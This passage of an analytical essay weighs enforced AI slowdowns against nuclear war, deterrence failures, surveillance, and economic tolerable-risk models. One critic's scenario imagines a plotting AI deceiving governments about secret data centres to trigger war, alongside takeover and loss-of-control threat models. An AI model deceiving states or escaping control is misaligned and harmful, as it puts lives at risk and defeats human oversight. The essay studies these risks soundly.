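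Other scientists doubt the famine figures. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) cites a rival group whose models produce less soot and milder effects. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) finds the most uncertainty in how much smoke the fires would make and how people would respond to the damage. Xia and colleagues assume that international food trade stops and that people adapt very little. According to *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system*, other researchers find that continued trade, food aid and rapid adaptation could prevent many, perhaps all, of the famine deaths. But the same article cites evidence that even a smaller war would severely disrupt trade, so it would be unwise to count on that outcome.

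Extinction is much less likely. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins conclude that a nuclear war probably wouldn't cause extinction directly but would leave humanity much less able to deal with other threats. Ord's estimates imply that only about one full-scale nuclear war in fifty would destroy humanity's long-term prospects.

How bad a war is compared with an AI catastrophe therefore depends on whether the survivors' recovery matters. If only people now alive count, a war that kills 5 billion of them is about 63% as bad as an AI catastrophe that kills all 8 billion. Lowering the AI risk by one percentage point would then be worth up to 1.6 points of added war risk. If only humanity's long-term survival counts, the war is just 2% as bad by Ord's figures, and the same reduction would be worth up to 50 points. The 50-point figure also depends on the survivors not later building a dangerous AI.

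A ranking by present harm can hide this difference. Benton (2026), in *Nuclear war and malicious use of AI could end humanity by 2100*, reports that a Lancet commission of 37 experts put those two dangers at the top of a list of 17 threats to health. The commission compared the threats by how many years of healthy life people would lose to each between 2025 and 2100, so the ranking does not count recovery after 2100.

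### Threatening a nuclear power

Critics of Yudkowsky's TIME article argue that threatening data centres in a nuclear-armed country would raise the risk of war without lowering the risk from AI. One critic imagines China's leader, Xi Jinping, threatening to bomb data centres in Silicon Valley unless the United States dismantles OpenAI and bans AI research within six months. The critic puts the chance of compliance below 1%, because the United States would suspect a bluff and expect more ultimatums if it gave in. It would be more likely to speed up its research and move its data centres out of reach. When the six months ran out, China would have to back down or risk a nuclear war.

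The critic also argues that if most governments were worried enough to risk nuclear war over AI, they would have better options. They could spend enormous sums on alignment research, impose sanctions or cut off a country's supply of chips. Someone deciding whether to support an airstrike should therefore use as a baseline the risk from AI in a world where governments were already that worried, which is probably much lower than p(doom) for the world today.

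An AI already plotting against humanity could also use the policy to start a war. It would only have to convince governments that a rival had a secret data centre. The critic accepts that the plan may still make sense for someone as sure of disaster as Yudkowsky.

One reader answered that Yudkowsky was only describing how to enforce a treaty, and that treaties sometimes need force behind them. Another replied that most treaties rely on sanctions, or on the threat that other members will stop complying too. Scher and colleagues have a better answer to the ultimatum example. The United States and China would lead their agreement from the start, which would make a confrontation between the two strongest AI powers less likely. They would offer other countries security and access to AI infrastructure in return for joining, so few should need to be threatened. If Russia stayed out, members would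 begin with export controls, diplomacy and sanctions. If those failed and members turned to force, they would face the danger the critic describes.

### Deterrence between rivals

States might make such threats even without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that no great power would do nothing while a rival built superintelligence, because the rival might dominate every other country or lose control of the AI and endanger everyone. Other states would therefore threaten to disable the project before it reached that point, and a state that expected this would have less reason to rush.

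They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear attacks. Under MAIM, a state threatens to stop a project in advance rather than to retaliate after an attack. To make this less dangerous, Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to say what they won't tolerate, begin with the mildest response, build data centres far from cities and develop ways to verify what their rivals are doing.

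Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* estimates how likely deterrence is to slow AI down if the United States is ahead and China makes the threats. China would have to expect that an American superintelligence would leave it almost powerless (70%). It would then have to act, and delay American AI by at least six months (60%). Finally, the United States would have to back down rather than risk a world war (60%). Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance.

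The same figures leave a 17% chance that China acts and the United States does not back down. This is not an estimate of the chance of nuclear war, because the United States might respond only by moving its work to safer sites. If one such case in ten led to nuclear war, the chance of nuclear war would be 1.7%. Delaney's 60% for backing down is far above the critic's 1% for giving in to an ultimatum, but Delaney assumes that China has already shown it is serious and thinks China might agree to limit its own AI too.

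### Miscalculation and escalation

Deterrence works only if each state can tell what the other is doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives the example of American officials who see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is racing ahead, when it is preparing a national cloud computing service. They attack, and China retaliates. They could also miss a real breakthrough, especially one that came from better algorithms and needed few extra chips. A government that feared missing one might attack on weak evidence, and its rival, expecting this, might attack first.

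False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose a rival starts a dash for superintelligence in 2% of years. Spies detect 90% of these dashes, but in 5% of the other years they mistake ordinary work for one. Over 1,000 years, they would raise 18 correct alarms and 49 false ones.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) warns instead that an attack might only delay a project. A few months' delay may not deter a government that expects to dominate the world if it succeeds and to be at a rival's mercy if it doesn't. To deter such a government, other states would have to threaten things unrelated to AI, which would make a wider war more likely. *Refining MAIM* recommends setting limits earlier and on things that are easier to observe, such as advanced chip production or large concentrations of computing power. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that if states protected their projects well against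 milder interference, only missile threats would be left, and deterrence would become dangerously unstable.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that most of these dangers come from the race to build superintelligence. Poor information and sudden breakthroughs would frighten rivals even if nobody had proposed MAIM, they argue, and agreed warnings and inspections should make rivals less likely to attack by mistake. They expect the automated research that leads to superintelligence to take months or years, which would leave time to respond. They add that threats can deter without exact limits. For example, the United States has never specified how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, and no rival has tested the limit.

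Proponents of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) are right to compare it with an unregulated race, because a world without rivalry is not an available option. But the comparison favors MAIM only if states adopt the inspections and warnings along with the threats. Threats are much easier to adopt, since a government can make them alone.

The more likely a government thinks it is to keep control of superintelligence, the more it has to gain from winning the race, and the harder it is to deter. Its rivals may fear a superintelligence that reliably obeys another state as much as one that escapes control, because it could be used against them. War over AI could therefore break out even between governments whose p(doom) is close to zero.

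Delaney says the choice between policies depends on how bad a nuclear war would be and how likely alignment is to succeed without a long delay. Someone who thinks alignment is nearly impossible without that delay might accept some strikes and some danger of escalation to get it. Others would rather make the race less frightening. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend making the AI industry more resilient and avoiding disruption to American technological progress. This is an attractive way to avoid war if the main danger is a hostile state, but it does little about an AI that escapes its makers.

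### Surveillance and lasting tyranny

Even if a ban never starts a war, it could give governments dangerous powers. In a 2019 paper, Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most inventions have been helpful or mixed, but one might be a black ball, a technology that destroys the civilisation discovering it unless people take extraordinary precautions. His "vulnerable world hypothesis" is that, if technology keeps advancing, devastation will eventually become extremely likely unless the world gets much better at preventive policing and global governance.

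One of Bostrom's examples is a world in which anyone could make a nuclear weapon from common materials. If one person in a million wanted to use one, police would have to stop nearly all of about 8,000 people. Bostrom described an extreme solution in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, AI screens the recordings, and officers respond to anything suspicious. He did not recommend building this system now, and he accepted that such powers could be abused. He thought the vulnerable world hypothesis gave a reason in favour of such powers, which people should weigh against the danger of tyranny.

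Advanced AI does not yet require anything like this, because developers need thousands of specialised chips and governments can watch the buildings that hold them. But Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary home computers will eventually become dangerous if algorithms keep improving. They doubt that anyone could monitor all those computers, and they think it would be wrong to try.

This is one reason their agreement restricts research too. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the forbidden work. Governments would check on them through interviews, intelligence gathering and whistleblowers. This is much less intrusive than watching everybody, but it would have to keep working for decades. If the research continued in secret, governments would have to choose between wider surveillance and a weaker ban.

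Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse the power to track researchers, monitor training and centralise AI infrastructure. Inspections might also leak sensitive information. They suggest keeping the powers narrow, sharing control among several countries and making the system transparent. They also argue that the present course is worse, because a company that built an aligned superintelligence might leave perhaps one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history.

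This comparison is strongest for people with a moderate p(doom). Nobody can rule through a superintelligence that has escaped human control, so someone who puts the risk of losing control at 95% can give at most a 5% chance to a human dictatorship based on superintelligence. For that person, the ban might well increase the danger of tyranny, but they could still support it because it reduces the much larger danger of extinction. Someone who puts the risk of losing control at 10% could give such a dictatorship a chance of up to 90%, and preventing it could be a major reason for the ban.

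The expected-value rule can include tyranny as well as war. If a permanent tyranny is half as bad as extinction, a ban that lowers AI risk by two percentage points is worth adopting if it raises the chance of such a tyranny by no more than four points. A tyranny that eventually collapses would do much less harm to future generations, so the ban could be worth adopting even with a higher chance of one.

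### Safety work that makes a failure worse

Even safety research might do harm, without threatening anybody. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, compare AI to a rock climber who is certain to fall. At four feet above the ground she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall, so it could turn a few broken bones into a fatal accident. They apply the same reasoning to AI:

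1. An AI safety failure is certain to happen at some point.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the result is likely to be.
3. Safety work delays the first failure until AI is more powerful.
4. People shouldn't do something they expect to make things worse.

They present this as a puzzle and invite readers to work out which premise is false. They define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. They don't object to safety measures in general, since sterilising surgical instruments, for example, doesn't make them more dangerous.

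An optimist could deny that failure is certain. Cappelen and his co-authors reply that safety has to work almost perfectly and depends on fallible people, while a powerful system can do great damage with much less precision. But their reply supports only the claim that failure is very likely. If good safety work could prevent disaster altogether, delaying the first failure might be worth some added danger.

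The argument also depends on what happens after an early accident. Suppose that, without safety work, an accident kills 10,000 people but leaves the world with a 50% risk of extinction if development continues. Safety work would prevent the accident and lower the risk to 40%. If the accident would have ended dangerous AI development 10% of the time, the risk without safety work is 45%, so the work is worth doing. If the accident would have ended it 30% of the time, the risk without safety work is only 35%, so the work makes extinction more likely. At 20%, the risk is the same with or without safety work, because the work also removes 20% of the original risk.

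Cappelen and his co-authors accept that if disaster will come anyway, preventing smaller accidents on the way may be right, but they don't think anyone can be sure it will. They also accept that some measures both prevent failures and make them less severe, like handles on the rock face that the climber can grab as she falls. Measures that limit what an AI can damage may work this way.

Someone with a very high p(doom) may easily accept the first premise, but the conclusion doesn't follow from that premise alone. If the first serious failure would kill everyone whenever it happened, as Yudkowsky expects, delaying it would give people more years of life, and there would be no smaller accident to learn from. The argument is most worrying for people who expect AI to cause survivable accidents first and governments to react strongly to them.

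### Break-even risk for a slowdown backed by force

Suppose the United States and China lead a ten-year slowdown, Russia refuses to take part, and the two countries threaten Russia's data centres. Greenblatt estimates that an international slowdown of about that length would leave a 7% risk of AI takeover, compared with about 40% otherwise, which is a reduction of a little over 80%. If such a deal has a 50% chance of breaking down, as estimated earlier, and a broken deal achieves nothing, the expected reduction is about 41%.

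Assume that an AI takeover kills all 8 billion people, and that a full-scale war kills 5 billion. Ignoring other costs,

*break-even risk = (added chance of war × 5 billion) ÷ (0.41 × 8 billion)*

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of the chance that a strike on a data centre would lead to nuclear war. *Preliminary Automated Determination of Edibility of Alternative Foods*, a paper on emergency food, cites two models that put the existing risk of full-scale nuclear war at about 1% a year, or nearly 10% over a decade. A strike that added one percentage point to the ten-year risk would raise it by about a tenth, and one that added ten points would roughly double it. The last column of the table uses Ord's figures, which imply that a nuclear war would be 2% as bad as an AI catastrophe.

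| Added chance of war over ten years | Expected deaths from the war | Break-even risk if only people now alive count | Break-even risk if only humanity's long-term survival counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5 million | 0.15% | 0.005% |
| 1% | 50 million | 1.5% | 0.05% |
| 10% | 500 million | 15% | 0.5% |

A tenfold change in the chance of war changes the break-even risk tenfold. Someone who counts only people now alive and puts the baseline risk at 10% should accept at most about a 6.6% added chance of war, so the slowdown is worth the danger if it adds 1% but not if it adds 10%. The limit is 26% for someone with a 40% baseline and 0.66% for someone with a 1% baseline.

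The death toll matters just as much. If the climate effects were mild and the war killed 500 million people instead of 5 billion, every figure in the third column would be a tenth as large. The slowdown's break-even risk would then be 1.5%, even if it added a 10% chance of war.

These figures leave out what people lose by waiting for AI. At today's death rate, about 620 million people will die in ten years. If AI would have saved a quarter of them, a ten-year slowdown would lose about 155 million lives. That is three times the expected deaths from a 1% chance of war, but less than a third of those from a 10% chance.

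## How the gains and losses are valued

Counting deaths leaves out how much AI might improve people's lives if it goes well, and the future lives that extinction would prevent. People who agree on every probability can still disagree about whether to build AI because they value these things differently.

Jones asked in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; journal version 2024) how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for faster economic growth. The answer depends heavily on how much extra wealth is worth to people who are already fairly rich.

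### What more wealth is worth

An extra dollar matters more to a poor person than to a rich one. The coefficient of relative risk aversion measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as a person consumes more. If the coefficient is 1, doubling a person's consumption halves the value of a further dollar. If it is 2, the value falls to a quarter, and if it is 3, to an eighth. People with a high coefficient gain little from getting richer, so they have little reason to risk what they have.

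With a coefficient of 1, well-being rises with the logarithm of consumption, so each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, without limit. With any coefficient above 1, well-being has an upper limit, however much consumption grows.

Jones spreads the $10 million value of a statistical life over the 40 years that a 40-year-old has left. Each year is then worth $250,000, or about six times what an average American consumes in a year. On a scale where death is 0 and an average American's life today is 6, his formulas give these values:

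| Consumption | Coefficient 1 | Coefficient 2 | Coefficient 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's American average | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Twice as much | 6.7 | 6.5 | 6.4 |
| 55 times as much | 10 | 6.98 | 6.5 |
| Infinite | No limit | 7 | 6.5 |

If the coefficient is 2, infinite wealth would make life only a sixth better than it is for the average American now.

### Forty years of AI, or none

In Jones's simpler model, society runs AI for as many years as it likes, then switches it off and keeps the standard of living it has reached. Each year of AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a fixed chance of extinction. Jones made up the two risk levels, 1% and 2% a year, for illustration.

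Consider one more year of AI at a risk of 1%. People gain 10% more consumption from then on. They also take a 1% chance of losing lives worth six times their consumption, which costs them the equivalent of 6% of consumption. The gain is larger, so they should go ahead. At a risk of 2% the cost is 12%, and they should switch AI off at once. In general, they should continue as long as

*value of a year of life, in years of consumption < growth rate ÷ yearly extinction risk*

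With 10% growth and a 1% risk, the right side is 10. The left side starts at 6 and rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and need the extra money less. If the coefficient is 1, the left side reaches 10 only when consumption has grown 55-fold. That takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction over that time is one in three. If the coefficient is 2, the left side reaches 10 after consumption has risen by 57%, which takes four and a half years.

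The next table gives the best length of time to run AI and the total chance of extinction over that time. Jones calculates the rows for 1% and 2%, and the others follow from his formula.

| Yearly extinction risk | Coefficient 1 | Coefficient 2 | Coefficient 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 940 years, 61% | 27 years, 2.6% | 14 years, 1.4% |
| 0.5% | 140 years, 50% | 11 years, 5.3% | 5.7 years, 2.8% |
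| 1% | 40 years, 33% | 4.5 years, 4.4% | 2.4 years, 2.4% |
| 1.5% | 6.7 years, 9.5% | 11 months, 1.4% | 6 months, 0.7% |
| 2% | None | None | None |

The advice changes to "none" at a yearly risk of about 1.7%, whatever the coefficient. Below that level, the choice of coefficient matters more than the risk. At a yearly risk of 1%, raising the coefficient from 1 to 2 cuts the acceptable total risk from 33% to 4.4%.

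With a coefficient of 1, a safer AI can justify a higher total risk, because people should run it for much longer. But running the AI for the 940 years in the top row would multiply consumption by more than 10⁴⁰, which is a good reason not to trust the logarithmic formula that far.

Jones points out that poor people should be more willing to gamble than rich people. If the coefficient is 2, a person who consumes half the American average should accept a yearly risk of up to 4%, and a person who consumes twice the average should refuse anything above 0.8%. At a risk of 1%, they would want opposite policies even if they agreed about everything else, and they can't each have their own policy because the risk is that AI kills everyone.

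### Why longer life matters more than wealth

Jones's other model is closer to the usual question about p(doom). Society decides once whether to adopt AI, and if things go wrong everyone dies immediately. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. With AI, consumption either grows by 10% a year or becomes infinite at once. AI might also halve the death rate, so that people live to 200 on average. These are the tolerable risks:

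| Coefficient | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite wealth | Infinite wealth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

The 7.1% for infinite wealth assumes a coefficient of 2, at which infinite wealth raises the value of life only from 6 to 7. That gain would be worth a risk of one in seven if the value would otherwise stay at 6. But ordinary growth would raise the average to 6.5 anyway, so AI adds only half a point. At a coefficient of exactly 1, infinite wealth would be worth any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that much of the economic literature uses coefficients above 1.

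Longer life has a much larger effect because it adds years instead of improving years that are already good. Jones says it is "in the same units" as extinction risk, since both change how long people can expect to live. In the model, people discount the future by 1% a year and have a 1% chance of dying each year, so the future is worth 50 years of life to them. Halving the death rate raises that to about 67 years. That gain alone would justify a risk of about 26% at a coefficient of 2, and faster growth adds only three more points. Bostrom's tolerable risk of 97% also comes from longer life, because he assumes that AI could extend life by more than a thousand years.

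Giving more weight to the distant future can raise or lower the tolerable risk. Jones lowers the discount rate while keeping the coefficient at 2 and assuming infinite wealth. If AI doesn't change the death rate, the tolerable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because people put more value on the future they might lose. If AI halves the death rate, the tolerable risk rises from 30% to 91%.

That 91% depends on the model's assumption that the birth rate stays the same when fewer people die. The population then grows faster forever, and with so little discounting the extra people outweigh almost everything else. Jones argues that the assumption isn't important, and offers a different example in which the same number of people are born every year. Doubling their lifespan then doubles the population, which would justify a risk of up to 50%, still very high but well below 91%.

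All these figures are based on the assumption that extinction is no worse than the sum of the individual deaths. Jones acknowledges that many people think it is worse, and valuing it that way would lower the tolerable risk.

### How another model arrives at 0.28%

*The Economics of p(doom)* uses similar mathematics but finds a much lower tolerable risk of 0.28%. (One sentence in the paper misprints this as 0.0028%.) Growiec and Prettner assume that AI raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year but does not lengthen life, that the planner discounts the future by 3% a year, and that the coefficient is 1.5. With a coefficient of 1, the tolerable risk is 45%.

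Most of the difference from Jones comes from the value of life. Growiec and Prettner set the value of life at zero when a person consumes only enough to subsist. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that amount, apparently because the model measures consumption in dollars and puts subsistence at one dollar a year. At a coefficient of 1.5, people are then 99.5% of the way to the ceiling on utility. A year of life is worth about 430 times a year's consumption, or roughly $20 million, compared with the $250,000 that Jones uses.

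The last column of the next table uses their growth and discount rates but Jones's value for a year of life, which is six years of consumption.

| Coefficient | Tolerable risk in the paper | Years of consumption that a year of life is worth | Tolerable risk if a year of life is worth six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 11 | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 430 | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 47,000 | 7.8% |

With that change, the tolerable risk is 16% at a coefficient of 1.5 and 7.8% at a coefficient of 2. The second figure is close to what Jones finds for AI that brings great wealth but not longer life. The 0.28% is therefore a poor guide to what a planner with ordinary values would accept. A planner whose coefficient is 1.5 or higher should still refuse the risks of 25% or more that some AI developers have mentioned, unless AI also extends life.

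Discounting gives less weight to extinction the later it comes. At a coefficient of 1.5, the planner would accept AI that was certain to kill everyone, as long as it did so at least 196 years after taking over. With a discount rate of 3%, life 196 years from now counts for about a 360th of what it counts for today. Few people who worry about human extinction would find this conclusion acceptable.

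Growiec and Prettner also ask how much consumption the planner would give up to remove the risk if nobody could stop AI development. They report the answer only for a coefficient of 1, because at higher coefficients the planner would either refuse AI or give up nearly everything. To remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever. To remove a 1% risk of immediate extinction and a further 1% risk 50 years later, the planner would give up 25%.

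These payments come out of an economy that grows by 30% a year, so they are less extreme than they sound. At that rate the economy becomes eight times as large in seven years, so giving up 87.5% of consumption is like starting the boom seven years late, and giving up 25% is like starting it one year late. The figures don't mean that a government should spend most of today's national income on AI safety, because that money would come from people who are not about to become a thousand times richer.

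Growiec and Prettner urge caution about their results because the formula uses the same coefficient for how people spread consumption over their lives and how much extinction risk humanity should accept. They add that a few political leaders or company heads will probably make the decision, and may be unusually willing to take risks. A company head with a coefficient of 1 could sincerely judge a 40% risk worth taking when most of the public would not.

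### The case for waiting millions of years

On the impersonal view, even infinite wealth for the living can look unimportant. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many people could live in our local supercluster of galaxies if humanity settled it. On his most cautious assumptions, every second of delay in settling it loses more than ten trillion potential lives. He nonetheless concluded that safety matters far more than the speed of technological development.

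Bostrom considered lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point worth a delay of more than ten million years, because galaxies last for billions of years. If humanity could flourish for a billion years, starting ten million years late would lose 1% of that time, and lowering the risk by one percentage point would gain as much in expectation. He added that someone who took the person-affecting view would have to balance speed against safety, the problem he returned to in 2026.

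The ten-million-year figure includes only the value lost by starting late. It leaves out the risk that another disaster destroys humanity during the delay. Ord's estimates imply that the existential risk from everything except AI is roughly 7% this century, or about one percentage point every 14 years. If a safe superintelligence would remove those other dangers, a one-point reduction in AI risk is worth a delay of about 14 years. A far longer pause than most people propose could still be worthwhile, provided that it keeps making AI safer.

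### When a higher risk adds nothing

Bostrom's argument also needs humanity to survive for a very long time after it gets past AI. The philosopher Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, asks what happens if the danger never goes away. He supposes that every century carries the same risk of extinction, *r*, and that each century humanity survives is worth the same amount, *v*. The expected value of the future is then

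*v × [(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v × (1 − r) ÷ r*

At a risk of 20% a century, the future is worth only four centuries. At 0.1% it is worth 999.

Now suppose a measure removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk and does nothing about later centuries. It raises the chance of surviving this century by *f × r*. If humanity does survive, this century and the ones after it are together worth *v ÷ r*. The measure is therefore worth

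*(f × r) × (v ÷ r) = f × v*

The risk cancels out. Halving this century's risk is worth half a century, whether the risk is high or low:

| Risk per century | Percentage points removed by halving this century's risk | Centuries gained if humanity survives this one | Value of the measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 | 5 | Half a century |
| 2% | 1 | 50 | Half a century |
| 0.2% | 0.1 | 500 | Half a century |

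In the expected-value rule used so far, removing a fixed share of the risk becomes more valuable as the baseline risk rises. In Thorstad's model its value stays the same, because a higher risk also means humanity has a shorter expected future to save. A measure that removes a tenth of the risk is worth a tenth of a century at any baseline, so it has no break-even risk. Someone with a p(doom) of 50% has no more reason to take it than someone with a p(doom) of 1%.

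If a dangerous measure might itself cause extinction, however, a shorter future reduces the harm it could do as well as the good, so it still has to remove more percentage points of risk than it adds. That is easier when the baseline risk is high.

A measure that removes a fixed number of percentage points of risk, rather than a fixed share, is less valuable when the risk is higher. Cutting the risk by one point is worth half a century when the risk is 2% a century, and a twentieth of a century when it is 20%.

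Thorstad tries several changes that might rescue the case for pessimists. One is to assume that future centuries will be worth more than this one because more people will be alive and their lives will be better. If the value of a century rises with the square of its number, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth about 50,000 present centuries at a risk of 0.2%, but fewer than five at 20%. Another is to assume that a measure reduces the risk in every future century too. At 20% a century, removing a tenth of the risk forever is worth only five ninths of a century, and removing nine tenths is worth 45 centuries.

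### If the danger soon passes

The case does hold if we assume that humanity is in a short dangerous period and will be much safer afterwards. The next table gives the value, in centuries, of removing a tenth of this century's risk if the risk is 20% per century until the dangerous period ends.

| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
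| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 27 | 0.1 |

(Thorstad's text gives 160 for a later risk of 0.1%, but his table and formula give 16.)

The baseline risk now matters again. If only this century is dangerous, the value of removing a fixed share of the risk rises in proportion to the baseline, as in the ordinary rule. If the danger lasts five centuries and later centuries are very safe, that value is highest when the risk is about 20% a century. Above that, humanity would probably die out in one of the other dangerous centuries, so saving it in this one achieves less.

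Thorstad doubts that the danger will pass so soon. Some writers hope that humanity will become wiser, but he thinks they have not explained how wisdom would cut the risk a hundredfold or more. Another argument, from economics, is that richer societies will spend more on safety. He replies that the greatest dangers come from new technology more than from consumption, and that safety technology can be dangerous too. A system for deflecting asteroids, for example, could also steer one towards Earth. Settling other planets would protect against asteroids and volcanoes, but a few colonists on Mars could hardly stop a superintelligence that had taken over Earth.

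These are good objections, but Thorstad explicitly leaves out the most important argument here, that AI itself could end the dangerous period. A superintelligence that served human interests might prevent wars, engineered pandemics and the creation of hostile rivals. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) mentions a related argument that faster technological progress can lower existential risk by bringing safety sooner.

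People who expect superintelligence to settle humanity's fate one way or the other can therefore reject the assumption of constant risk, but only if they believe that success would last. If success led to competing AI systems that kept inventing new weapons, the danger might continue, and then Thorstad's result would apply.

### Surviving into a worse future

People want more from the future than survival. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) criticises economic models of AI for measuring success only by consumption, total utility or survival, which leaves much of what makes a life good unspecified.

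In *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), MacAskill and Assadi show that this can change which measures are worth taking, even for people who care mainly about the distant future. They imagine that terrorists will soon be able to make a weapon that kills everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from 1% to zero, but it would also be more authoritarian and less diverse, making the future 5% less valuable at all later times. They divide the effect of such a measure into two parts:

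*(change in chance of survival × value of the original future) + (new chance of survival × change in the future's value)*

If the original future is worth 100, the world government gains 1 by removing the 1% risk to survival and loses 5 by making the future worse. The world government is therefore not worth having, though someone who cared only about survival would choose it. It would be worth having only if the baseline risk were above 5%.

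The same calculation applies to the AI ban that removes a fifth of the risk. Suppose it carries no danger of war, but the surveillance and central control it requires make the surviving future 5% worse. At a baseline risk of 50%, the ban raises the expected value of the future from 50 to 57. At 10%, it lowers the value from 90 to 87.4. The ban breaks even at a baseline risk of about 21%, the same as the earlier ban with a 10% chance of a war that would kill half of all people.

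MacAskill and Assadi argue against Bostrom's proposed rule that people concerned with the good of the world should maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. The rule would work if every possible future were either excellent or nearly worthless, but they think many would fall in between. For example, a permanent dictator could use the world's resources well or badly, and groups with different values could divide up space.

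One defence of the rule is that value might have an upper limit, as it does in Jones's model when the coefficient is above 1. Almost any decent future might then be close to the best possible. MacAskill and Assadi admit this is intuitive. They describe a future with a hundred billion happy people, no war and very little suffering, and can't think of anything so much better that it would justify a 99.9% risk of extinction. But they doubt that suffering has a similar limit. If it doesn't, some futures in which humanity survives could be far worse than extinction, and the rule would fail for that reason instead.

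MacAskill and Assadi argue that a 5% loss could last forever, even though governments have eventually fallen in the past, because AI could make institutions permanent. They say an AI told to enforce a constitution could copy itself exactly and check its goals against stored backups. A dictator who held power for only ten years might use that time to extend their rule until such an AI was available.

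Their argument can also support a pause. They suggest delaying AGI by international agreement to give people longer to think about how to share power and which values to preserve. If the delay raised the value of a future in which humanity survives by 5%, without changing the risk of extinction, it would be worth as much as a 4.5-percentage-point increase in the chance of survival to someone who puts the baseline risk at 10%, but only a 0.25-point increase to someone who puts it at 95%.

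### Testing the case for a long pause

The forum post *Pausing AI is positive expected value* makes a simple version of the impersonal case. It compares building superintelligence in 2034, with a 50% chance of success, to building it in 2100, with a 70% chance. Success in 2034 is worth $10²⁶. Waiting reduces that by $10²⁴, or 1%, because billions more people die of cancer and old age and others suffer in ways AI could have prevented. Failure costs $10¹⁸, which is too little to affect the comparison. The expected value is about $5 × 10²⁵ for 2034 and $7 × 10²⁵ for 2100, so waiting is better. The post argues that no reasonable choice of numbers would change this conclusion.

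The next table tests that claim by changing one assumption at a time. A certain success in 2034 counts as 100.

| Assumption | Superintelligence in 2034 | Superintelligence in 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| The post's own figures | 50 | 69 |
| 20% risk of extinction every century, before and after AI | 50 | 60 |
| Enforcing the pause makes the surviving future 30% worse | 50 | 49 |
| The planner discounts the future by 3% a year | 50 | 10 |
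| Only people now alive count, with Bostrom's life expectancies | 50 | 16 |

Constant risk doesn't reverse the advice, but it makes the pause much less important. Humanity has an 86% chance of lasting until 2100, which lowers the overall chance of success to 60%. Success brings only about five more centuries, so the pause gains roughly half a century rather than a fifth of an almost endless future. This row is also a reply to one commenter's objection that civilisation might collapse while it waited for AI. Waiting would be the worse choice only if the risk of collapse exceeded about 40% a century.

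The last two rows reverse the advice. If the planner discounts the future by more than about 0.5% a year, the loss from delay outweighs the gain in safety, and governments commonly use higher rates. On the person-affecting view, someone alive in 2034 could expect about 700 more years of life if AI arrived at once, but only about 220 if it arrived in 2100, because four in five people alive in 2034 would die before then. The post's conclusion therefore holds for people who give future generations nearly full weight, but many reasonable people give them less.

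Diminishing returns change the answer again, because the post treats the loss of the present world as trivial beside what AI could add. If the coefficient is 2 and AI doesn't lengthen life, the present world already has most of the value that any future could have, and the tolerable risk is about 7%. The risk of failure is 50% in 2034 and still 30% in 2100, so the planner should reject both dates and either wait until AI is much safer or do without it.

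Someone who accepts the post's values still needs to believe that the pause would help. At a baseline risk of 50%, the pause has to raise the chance of success by only half a percentage point to make up for the 1% of the future's value lost through delay. At 5%, it has to remove almost one percentage point, or about a fifth of the risk. Below 1%, even a pause that removed all the risk would not be worth it. These thresholds come from the post's guess that 66 years of delay would forfeit 1% of the future's value. If the future lasted a billion years, as Bostrom imagined, the loss would be less than a ten-millionth, and almost any lasting reduction in risk would justify the wait.

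## Whether estimates of AI risk can guide the decision

A break-even risk is useful only to someone who can tell whether the real risk is above or below it. Individual estimates are little help, because they cover almost every possible value. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from under 0.01% (the AI researcher Yann LeCun) to 99.9% (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy). Researchers have therefore asked large groups the same questions, in surveys of AI experts and in forecasting tournaments.

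### What AI researchers told the surveys

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, which wrote to about 20,000 people who had published in six leading AI venues and received 2,778 responses. AI Impacts asked each respondent one of three versions of a question about how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". One version had no time limit, one covered the next 100 years, and one concerned only disasters that happen because people can't control advanced AI. The median answer was 5% for two versions and 10% for the other.

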